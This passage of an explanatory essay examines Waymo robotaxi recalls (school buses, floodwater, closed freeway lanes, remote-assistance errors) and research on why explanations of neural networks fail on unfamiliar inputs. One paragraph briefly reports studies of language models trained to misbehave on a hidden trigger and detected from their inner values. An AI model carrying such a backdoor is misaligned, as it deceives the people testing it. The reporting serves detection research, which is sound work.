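| 17 June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Cars kept off freeways, with a final remedy to follow |
| 19 November 2026 | Mishandled an officer's hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

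News reports disagree about the size of the November recalls. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, notes one report of 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) both give 4,488. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the June filing also gives 3,871 but covered only freeway-capable cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's software, whereas the November recalls covered the fifth and sixth generations.

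### How the service works

The cars detect their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Waymo rates its driving system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving itself and doesn't need a person to take over, but only within set areas or conditions.

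The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the areas where Waymo may operate in the state. Until 21 November 2025, it limited Waymo to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in the south, mainly the city of Los Angeles, but it then enlarged the permitted area, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. By November 2026, Waymo operated in 13 areas across the United States and drove on freeways in five of them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

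These limits let a company avoid some unfamiliar situations by not driving where they are likely, but only if someone knows in advance where they will occur.

When a car's software is uncertain about something, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent in an office, for example in Novi, Michigan. The agent gives information or advice, and the car keeps driving itself. Remote assistance is a form of abstention, like the Thai screening system's referral of doubtful photographs to a specialist, except that the car needs an answer within seconds.

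### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus folded in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, lists this as the first known case of the defect. The company received 12 traffic citations for similar cases between 25 September and 14 November, none of which involved a collision. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

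Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, the company changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to get it out of the way.

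This was not a failure of extrapolation, because school buses are common on American streets and the cars had recognised them well enough to stop or begin stopping. According to Waymo, the features had been in the software earlier without causing this behaviour. The roads were the same, but one part of the software had changed, and another part responded badly to its predictions. Uber's planner in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it acted on an object class and a predicted path that kept changing.

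Waymo noticed that its cars on the road were failing more often to stay stopped for school buses, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction in all its cars, so the software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo might have caught the problem earlier by replaying recorded encounters with school buses through the faulty release before installing it.

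But Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Education Week (2026) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, and that a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. The Austin and Atlanta districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to check whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

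The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The defective release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. If there had been 12 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 6 to 2.5. The later incidents do show that the correction did not prevent every violation. They may have had several causes, and in at least one case a person made the decisive mistake.

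### A wrong answer from remote assistance

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB, which is still investigating.

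The car was right to stop and ask, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited. People driving ordinary cars did no better. Three passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped, a fourth did so before the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it. Both people and machines can therefore mishandle school buses.

Handing a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person's answer is reliable enough for the decision. If passing a school bus while its signals are active does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 in 1,000. If the car initially puts that chance at 50 per cent, and agents asked whether the signals are active are wrong 1 time in 100, a "No" lowers the chance only to 1 in 100, which is still ten times too high. A second agent's "No" would lower it to about 1 in 10,000 if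 the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they might not be if both agents were looking at the same unclear picture.

Remote assistance can also run short of staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an agent, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the replies. A single request causes little trouble, but the company could have expected many at once in any large power cut.

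### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that it might not be able to get through, slowed and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

This car detected the danger, though a network might well fail to recognise a flooded road, which is rarer than a school bus. Elton's warning light had in effect come on, but the car only slowed down when it should have stopped.

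As a temporary remedy, Waymo changed its maps and used weather information to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that when heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco that day, Waymo had tracked the storm and already reduced the number of cars in service. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down before the company paused the service at around 11 a.m. These incidents don't necessarily mean that the recall's remedy failed, because the recall concerned faster roads. But they suggest that a forecast may predict a storm without predicting which streets will flood.

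### Construction zones and closed lanes

Two of the five recalls concern closed roads. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identify closures and made other changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

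Elliot Slade, a passenger, told a local television station that the car sped up to about 70 mph in the construction lane and that "no one was picking up" when he and his fiancée called for help (The Washington Times (2026)).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May events. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo's update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

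By autumn, the robotaxis were entering closed lanes again. Rivers reports that the recall documents list eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. The car moved onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

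On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, both for carrying passengers and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every state, but it still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

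The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and respond to them properly. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department has set no date for lifting the restriction. At the end of November, the cars were still off the freeways.

These events fit Elton's argument better than the school-bus cases do. Crews set out cones and signs in many different arrangements, and a car may meet one unlike any in its training data. This would also explain why the June update did not last, since a correction based on the arrangements in Phoenix and San Francisco might not carry over to new ones. Marcus would say that the software lacks an abstract rule. A person can understand that cones close a lane without having seen that arrangement before.

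But under the filing's second possible cause, a car could correctly identify a construction zone and still enter it to avoid, say, a slow vehicle ahead. More examples of cones would not correct that. Waymo's end-to-end system keeps readable outputs, so its engineers could probably tell the two causes apart by checking whether the log included a construction zone when the car entered it. The public filing joins the two causes with "and/or" and doesn't specify how many of the seven cars had each problem.

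A shortage of experience can't be the whole explanation either. Road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures, so Waymo could have put them on its maps, and the cars did not need to recognise them from the signs alone. Waymo later made changes to identify planned closures better. It could not have mapped the traffic break, because police decide on one at short notice. The traffic break is the most plausible case of extrapolation among the freeway events, although the car might have classified the patrol vehicles as slow traffic and overtaken them as usual.

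### An officer out of view

The other November recall came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The car responded to the officer's directions at first, even though an officer directing traffic is unusual. A human driver who then lost sight of the officer would normally assume that the last instruction still applied. The car may have dropped the instruction when the officer went out of view, much as Uber's software dropped Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. If so, the weakness was in how the software kept track of events over time, and engineers could have tested for it by having a truck pass in front of an officer on a closed course.

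### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025. The company calculated that they had 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. By November 2026, Waymo was reporting 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

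A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, so Waymo's cars had driven about 237 lifetimes' worth of miles. Waymo produces the comparison itself and has an interest in the result, but only a very large bias in the method could account for a gap of 92 per cent.

The comparison deals mainly with surface streets, so it is little help in judging whether the cars are safe on freeways. Waymo also pauses its service in some storms, while the human average includes people who drive through them. And 170.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates reliably. American roads have very roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in about two over that distance.

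Crash rates also leave out most of the events behind the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or from the closed lanes. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, but it still exposes children to a risk that the law exists to prevent.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. The NTSB reported that the car had been going 17 mph and braked before the impact, and that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. This crash counts in the statistics, but an average over millions of miles can't show whether a careful driver would have gone past that school more slowly.

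### How a safer driver can be worse in rare situations

Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in ordinary traffic and one in an unusual situation such as a closed lane. Suppose also that robotaxis driving the same distance have 90 per cent fewer crashes in ordinary traffic (9.9) but five times as many in unusual situations (5). Their total is 14.9, about 85 per cent fewer than the human drivers had. Robotaxis can therefore be much safer on average and still be five times as dangerous in unusual situations.

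A robotaxi can achieve this because most human crashes have ordinary causes, such as drinking, speeding, tiredness or looking at a phone. Software avoids those causes without understanding anything unusual. Sober, attentive people are often good at working out a strange scene, but that ability prevents only a small share of crashes.

The average would get worse if the robotaxis met unusual situations more often. If they moved to roads with ten times as many closures, the human total in this example would rise from 100 to 109 and the robotaxi total from 14.9 to 59.9. The robotaxis would still be safer overall, but their advantage would shrink from 85 to 45 per cent. A good record on surface streets is therefore weak support for expanding onto freeways, where the mix of situations differs.

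Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a scene that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others, as happened to the seven cars on 18 May. A human driver may still correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread. An update can also change the whole fleet's behaviour within days. The record of 170.7 million miles combines many versions of the software, and nobody could have predicted from it that the August 2025 release would start driving past school buses.

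The same features make a mistake easier to correct, at least in principle. Waymo updated every car affected by the school-bus defect in 12 days, and nobody could retrain all the drivers in Austin that quickly. How much an update helps depends on whether engineers have found the cause, and the later incidents with school buses and closed lanes suggest they had found only part of it.

### What the filings leave out

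The three recall reports for school buses, floodwater and construction zones use a standard form with a space for a "description of the cause", which Waymo left blank each time. The school-bus report explains the cause in two paragraphs elsewhere on the form, and the construction report gives the two possible causes already described. The flood report describes the car's behaviour but doesn't explain it.

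None of the three reports describes the training data, so outsiders can't check how many flooded roads or closed lanes the software had learned from. The reports also don't specify whether an engineer wrote the rule about priority vehicles or a network learned it, or whether the corrections involved retraining. Without these details, nobody outside the company can say with confidence which failures were due to extrapolation.

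The reports also lack some simpler figures. A count of school-bus violations means little without the number of school buses that the cars met and stopped for correctly. The reports also don't include how often remote agents give wrong answers, or how many of the school-bus incidents after November 2025 involved a wrong answer. Waymo must have much of this data in its logs. The NTSB obtained comparable records from Uber after the Tempe crash, and its investigation of the Austin incidents may make some of Waymo's public.

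## Explanations tested on inputs unlike the training data

A few readable rules may reproduce many of a network's answers but misdescribe how it reaches them, which is the worry behind step 4 of Elton's argument. For example, if an engineer used Waymo's logs to write a short account of how the cars recognise a closed lane, the account might match everything the cars had done on ordinary roads and still be wrong about an unusual arrangement of cones. Such a mistake does little harm on familiar inputs, because an accuracy test already shows how the network performs there, but people need the explanation for inputs that nobody has tested.

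### Two ways to find a vertebra

Elton guessed that his group's network for finding the L1 vertebra picked out something like the bright object in the middle of the image, rather than counting down from the ribs as a radiologist does. If technicians frame every scan the same way, L1 is always near the middle, so "it finds the first vertebra below the ribs" accurately summarizes the network's inputs and outputs.

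Suppose a technician scans a patient's chest and abdomen together, so that the middle of the image lies several vertebrae higher. Counting from the ribs still finds L1, but the cruder procedure picks a vertebra with ribs attached. Someone with a mechanistic explanation would expect this mistake, while someone who relied on the summary would expect a correct answer.

### Equally accurate models that work differently

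Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models work differently inside, makes it hard to tell such procedures apart from the data alone. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a simple demonstration with 10,000 simulated credit scores. Each score follows the formula

850 + 2.5 × years of history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × missed payments − 100 × share of credit in use

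Li trained five kinds of model on these data, all with low error, and used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the four inputs. Under the formula, inquiries move a score by 37.5 points on average, history by 31.25, credit use by 25 and missed payments by 24. SHAP's estimates ranged from 35.6 to 41.8 points for inquiries and from 27.7 to 35.4 for history. For two of the five models, SHAP ranked missed payments above credit use, reversing their true order.

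The disagreements are small, and all five explanations ranked inquiries first and history second. Li expects larger disagreements where the true relationship is more complex. This is plausible, but the table doesn't test it.

Language models provide stronger evidence. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models that differed only in their random starting point fell into groups, each with its own way of generalising and its own internal mechanism. Most studies of such mechanisms examine a single model, so their findings may not apply to another model trained in the same way. However, one study that compared models found that the broad mechanisms stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training.

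Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that testing a model's predictions can't always reveal such differences. Their proof needs only two models and one unused input. Suppose a hospital's records include an entry v, which is 1 if the patient received a new contrast dye and 0 otherwise. No patient in the training or test data received the dye, so v is always 0 there. One model computes a risk score s, and the other computes s + 5v. The two models give identical answers on all the available data, so they also match on every measure of accuracy or confidence. Once the hospital starts using the dye, the second model adds 5 to the score of every patient who receives it.

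An inspector who read the weights would see the 5, but no summary of inputs and outputs on the old patients could reveal it. This is a good argument for mechanistic explanations. Shakhovska and colleagues present the pair of models as proof that the problem can occur, not as a typical case, though something similar can easily arise by accident. In a simple model that starts from random weights, training never adjusts the weight on an input that is always zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. The theorem covers only tests done before the change. Testing both models on a few patients who had received the dye would reveal the difference without anyone reading the weights.

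### Nested brackets

Mechanistic explanations have a weakness because researchers usually have to simplify a network before they can interpret it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

They trained small transformers on sequences of 20 types of brackets, such as ( { } < > ). Brackets must close in the right order, so after ( { } < > the next closing bracket can only be a round one. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Depth is the number of brackets open at any point, and none of the 200,000 training sequences went deeper than 10. The team scored the networks only on closing brackets at least ten places after the brackets they close.

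The networks had two layers. The first appeared to work out the depth at each position, and the second to find the most recent open bracket at the same depth. For this search, the second layer gives each position a "query", 32 numbers encoding what to look for, and a "key", 32 numbers encoding what is there. It then gives the most attention to the earlier positions whose keys best match the query.

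Friedman and colleagues simplified only this search. In one version, they took queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences, found the few combinations of the 32 numbers that varied most, and discarded everything else. Researchers often do this before plotting a network's inner values. In another, they kept all 32 numbers but made the network attend only to the best match.

| Test sequences | Original network | Copy with fewer numbers | Copy with single best match |
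|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, with other bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100 per cent the same predictions, with only 4 numbers | Close to the original |
| New structures, same maximum depth | Almost perfect | Often differs from the original | Close to the original |
| Greater depth, up to 20 | About 75 per cent correct | Differs, and does worse at some depths | Slightly more accurate than the original |

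Studying the copy with four numbers would therefore have led someone to underestimate how well the network handles new structures, and studying the copy with a single best match would have led them to overestimate how well it handles greater depth.

Without the discarded numbers, the copy still encoded whether the depth was odd or even, but it encoded the exact depth only imprecisely. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is probably enough in a short sequence with few open brackets to choose from. In longer sequences, the copy tended to pick a bracket at the wrong depth, off by an even number. With eight numbers, the copy made much the same mistakes as the original at familiar depths, but at depths 11 and 12 it failed in some cases where the original succeeded.

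An appendix to the study changes how to read the middle row of the table. The sequences with familiar structures had at most 30 brackets, far fewer than most training sequences. When the team drew new sequences the same way as the training data, nearly all had new structures, and the results almost matched those for long sequences in the middle row. The copy with four numbers therefore failed on ordinary new cases from the training distribution. It looked faithful only because the familiar structures were short and easy. Of the three tests, only the one with greater depth required extrapolation.

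The team also trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention component at a time and counted how often the simplified network agreed with the original, using only cases that the original got right. Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages. One component appeared to help the network repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying it cut agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code has other clues to which bracket comes next.

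### When rare cases become common

An explanation that is wrong about rare cases can look accurate until those cases become common. Suppose the rule about ribs predicts the vertebra network's answer on every scan except those with the unusual framing described earlier. At a hospital where 100 of 10,000 scans have that framing, the rule matches the network on 99 per cent of scans. At another hospital, where 2,000 of 10,000 scans have it, the same rule matches the same network on only 80 per cent.

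Li proves a general version. Suppose that an explanation and the model it explains have average errors within ε of each other on the original data, but that there is some region where the explanation's error is higher by at least δ. Now replace a fraction λ of the data with cases from that region. On the new mixture, the explanation's error exceeds the model's by at least

λδ − ε

In the example, an error is any scan on which the rule disagrees with the network. Then δ is 1, because the rule is wrong about every scan with the unusual framing, and ε is 0.01. Raising the share of those scans from 1 to 20 per cent means replacing about 19 per cent of the data, so the theorem guarantees an extra error of at least 0.19 − 0.01 = 0.18, and the actual figure is 0.20.

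Li calls such a shift modest. It is smaller than the difference in pneumonia rates between the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

The theorem assumes that the explanation is wrong somewhere. Li argues that anything simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, but this isn't always true. The formula 3x₁ + 2x₂ is much simpler than the infinitely wide network that computes it, and the two agree on every input. Li also writes that the shift leaves the model itself unaffected. If errors are measured against true outcomes instead of the model's own answers, the theorem guarantees only that the model's error changes by at most λ times the largest possible error. With λ at 0.19, the model's error could increase almost as much as the explanation's.

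The result is also little help in finding the region, because the hospital in the example would have to know that framing mattered before it could count the unusual scans.

### Checking whether heat maps depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing learned remained. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

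Maps made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Maps made with GradCAM did change, as did maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the answer. Maps from some other methods changed partly. Their maps of a bird still showed its outline after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the marks for and against the answer were scrambled. These methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image itself remains visible in the map.

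The team also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps. A doctor judging by eye could therefore find a map convincing even if it contained no information about the diagnosis.

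Elton cites this study as showing that heat maps stay nearly the same when the weights or labels are scrambled. That is too broad, since the plain gradient and GradCAM passed the study's tests. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these images, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

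Two other experiments that Elton cites tested whether explanations are useful. In one, researchers removed the parts of images that standard heat maps marked as important and retrained the network. Those parts mattered no more than parts chosen at random. In the other, people used four kinds of explanation to predict how a model would behave. Only one kind improved their predictions, and only on data in tables.

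### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Even a map that depends on the network may not reveal a shortcut, such as the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. In the X-ray study, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to confirm that features they already suspected were shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user has no such suspicion.

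The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. For a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time.

Heat maps of the faulty network usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it. But heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when a network did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the network uses a shortcut. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background.

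Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged networks that identify dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each one, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
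|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned. The medians are slightly more encouraging, because heat maps and named concepts lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal network's at 4. But 3 is a neutral rating, and a hospital would need its staff to reject the faulty network. The only group whose median fell below 3 had received both a warning and ratings of named concepts, one of which was the shortcut.

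*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of networks that use a shortcut with explanations of networks that don't. This is a fair way to rank explanation methods, but a hospital that has bought one network has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

### Features and probes inside language models

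Newer methods work with a network's inner values instead of the pixels or words it receives. A sparse autoencoder rewrites thousands of inner values as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Researchers fit the dictionary to examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar text just as a network can.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, divide the information that a dictionary misses on unfamiliar text into two parts:

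total loss = loss with the best possible directions + extra loss from using the old directions

Suppose that, on familiar text, a model's inner values vary along a single line, and the dictionary covers only that line. If the line turns by 30 degrees on unfamiliar text, the old dictionary misses 25 per cent (sin² 30°) of the signal's squared size. This is all extra loss, because a dictionary turned by the same 30 degrees would miss nothing.

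Lim and colleagues correct the directions without labels, using about 2,048 samples of the model's inner values on the new text. The correction takes less than three seconds on the two smaller models they tested. To check an explanation, they switch off the 32 features it ranks highest and measure how far the score of the model's answer falls. A bigger fall means the explanation found features that mattered more. For Pythia-1.4B reading financial filings, the measure rose from 0.83 to 1.65 after the correction. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, on questions designed to provoke false statements, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

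In one case, the predicted next word was "American". The three selected features together pushed the model away from words for nationalities according to the old dictionary, but towards them according to the corrected one. The same features were active with the same strength in both, so the old explanation got the direction of their effect wrong.

Turning the dictionary to the right directions was not enough by itself, and on GPT-2, the smallest model, it made the explanation worse, lowering the measure from 0.74 to 0.44. The measure rose to 0.96 only after the team also refitted the individual features. An engineer also has to notice that the text has changed and collect samples of the new text, so the method suits a lasting change better than a single strange input.

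Explanation tools can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one concept from a network's internal values. The training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3, much like the missing fog at night in the earlier driving example. Both tools failed on the missing pair. In a small artificial example, sparse coding recovered all three concepts. It searches for the best combination of features for each input, whereas a sparse autoencoder applies a fixed formula.

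In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal values to predict whether its answers would be right on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They focused on values that play a distinctive causal role in producing the answer. On unfamiliar inputs, these values predicted errors better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. Such a predictor could provide the kind of warning Elton wanted, though someone first has to identify the right values for each task.

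Barez and colleagues describe another success. Researchers had trained models to misbehave when their input contained a particular trigger. Ordinary tests did not reveal the behaviour, but other researchers detected it from the models' inner values. This resembles the contrast-dye example, in which two models look identical until they receive a new input.

Barez and colleagues also warn that these tools can fail without any sign. Engineers can steer a language model, for instance to make it less abusive, by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers it computes internally, but the pattern may stop working on new slang or in another language. Similarly, if researchers look for a harmful mechanism in a simplified copy of a model and find none, the original may still contain one.

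### Simplification and interpolation

Elton bases step 4 largely on the claim that networks interpolate, but most of the failures in these experiments don't depend on whether that claim is true. Li's calculation would apply equally to a summary of a tax code that left out a rare exemption. Guided Backpropagation failed its first test because its maps depended more on the image than on the network. In the bracket experiment, the network seems to have followed a fairly general rule and handled new structures almost perfectly, while the simplified copy did not.

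Interpolation matters more for the explanations themselves. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to choose which numbers to keep, and Lim and colleagues' original dictionaries came from familiar text. Both explanations are models fitted to examples, so Elton's step 3 applies to them as much as to the network. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar sequences when simplifying might narrow the gap in some cases, and Lim and colleagues' corrections support this.

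But fitting the copies to data can't be the whole problem, because the copy restricted to the single best match was not fitted to any data and still failed to match the original network at greater depth. There the original often gave its highest score to the correct bracket but made errors because it spread too much attention over others. The copy attended only to the highest-scoring bracket, so it did not reproduce those errors.

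Interpolation could still indirectly make networks harder to explain. A short explanation of a network that relies on thousands of weak clues has to leave most of them out, whereas the modular addition network relied on a few circles, and a short explanation of it worked. This link is plausible, but none of these experiments measured how the amount a network interpolates affects the accuracy of its explanations. Tidy networks can also be hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes addition on a clock. Researchers published one explanation of these networks in 2023 and a rival one in 2024, and a 2025 study found both incomplete.

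Step 4 is therefore still a valid warning, but mainly because short summaries of a network leave things out, not because networks interpolate. A hospital can check whether a summary still matches a network on its own patients by comparing the summary's predictions with the network's answers, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. If they differ, the summary no longer describes the network there. Even if they agree, the network may be wrong, or may work differently from the way the summary suggests.

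## Three proposals: interpretable models, self-explaining networks, and testing without explanation

If a short summary of a network can be wrong about unfamiliar cases, a hospital could choose a model that needs no summary. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences. These models are simple enough that a person can follow how they reach each answer. Elton expected networks to remain in use and wanted them to supply their own explanations. Others, mostly in medicine, think hospitals should judge a model by testing it, whether or not anyone can explain it.

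### Models that people can read

Rudin begins by arguing that if an explanation always matched the black box, it would be an equally good model, and the hospital could use it instead. An explanation that matches for, say, 90 per cent of patients is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are.

An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a rule based on race could reproduce many predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused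 COMPAS of depending on race.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand what a system does and make better decisions with it. This is compatible with Rudin's point, since an explanation can help on average and still mislead a doctor about an unusual patient.

Many engineers accept black boxes because they expect simpler models to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predict an arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs over 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one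 error.

However, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best network. A contest on credit data provides better evidence. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations added afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as well.

Rudin also draws a hopeful conclusion from the Rashomon effect, which Elton treats as a warning. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple, though this doesn't prove that an accurate simple model exists for any particular task. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

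### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

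The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them that treatment.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma rule from the networks, but they rejected the networks because they could not find out what else the networks had learned. For instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, when pregnant women also did well only because doctors treated them aggressively. The project used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

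Caruana and colleagues later returned to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model of the form

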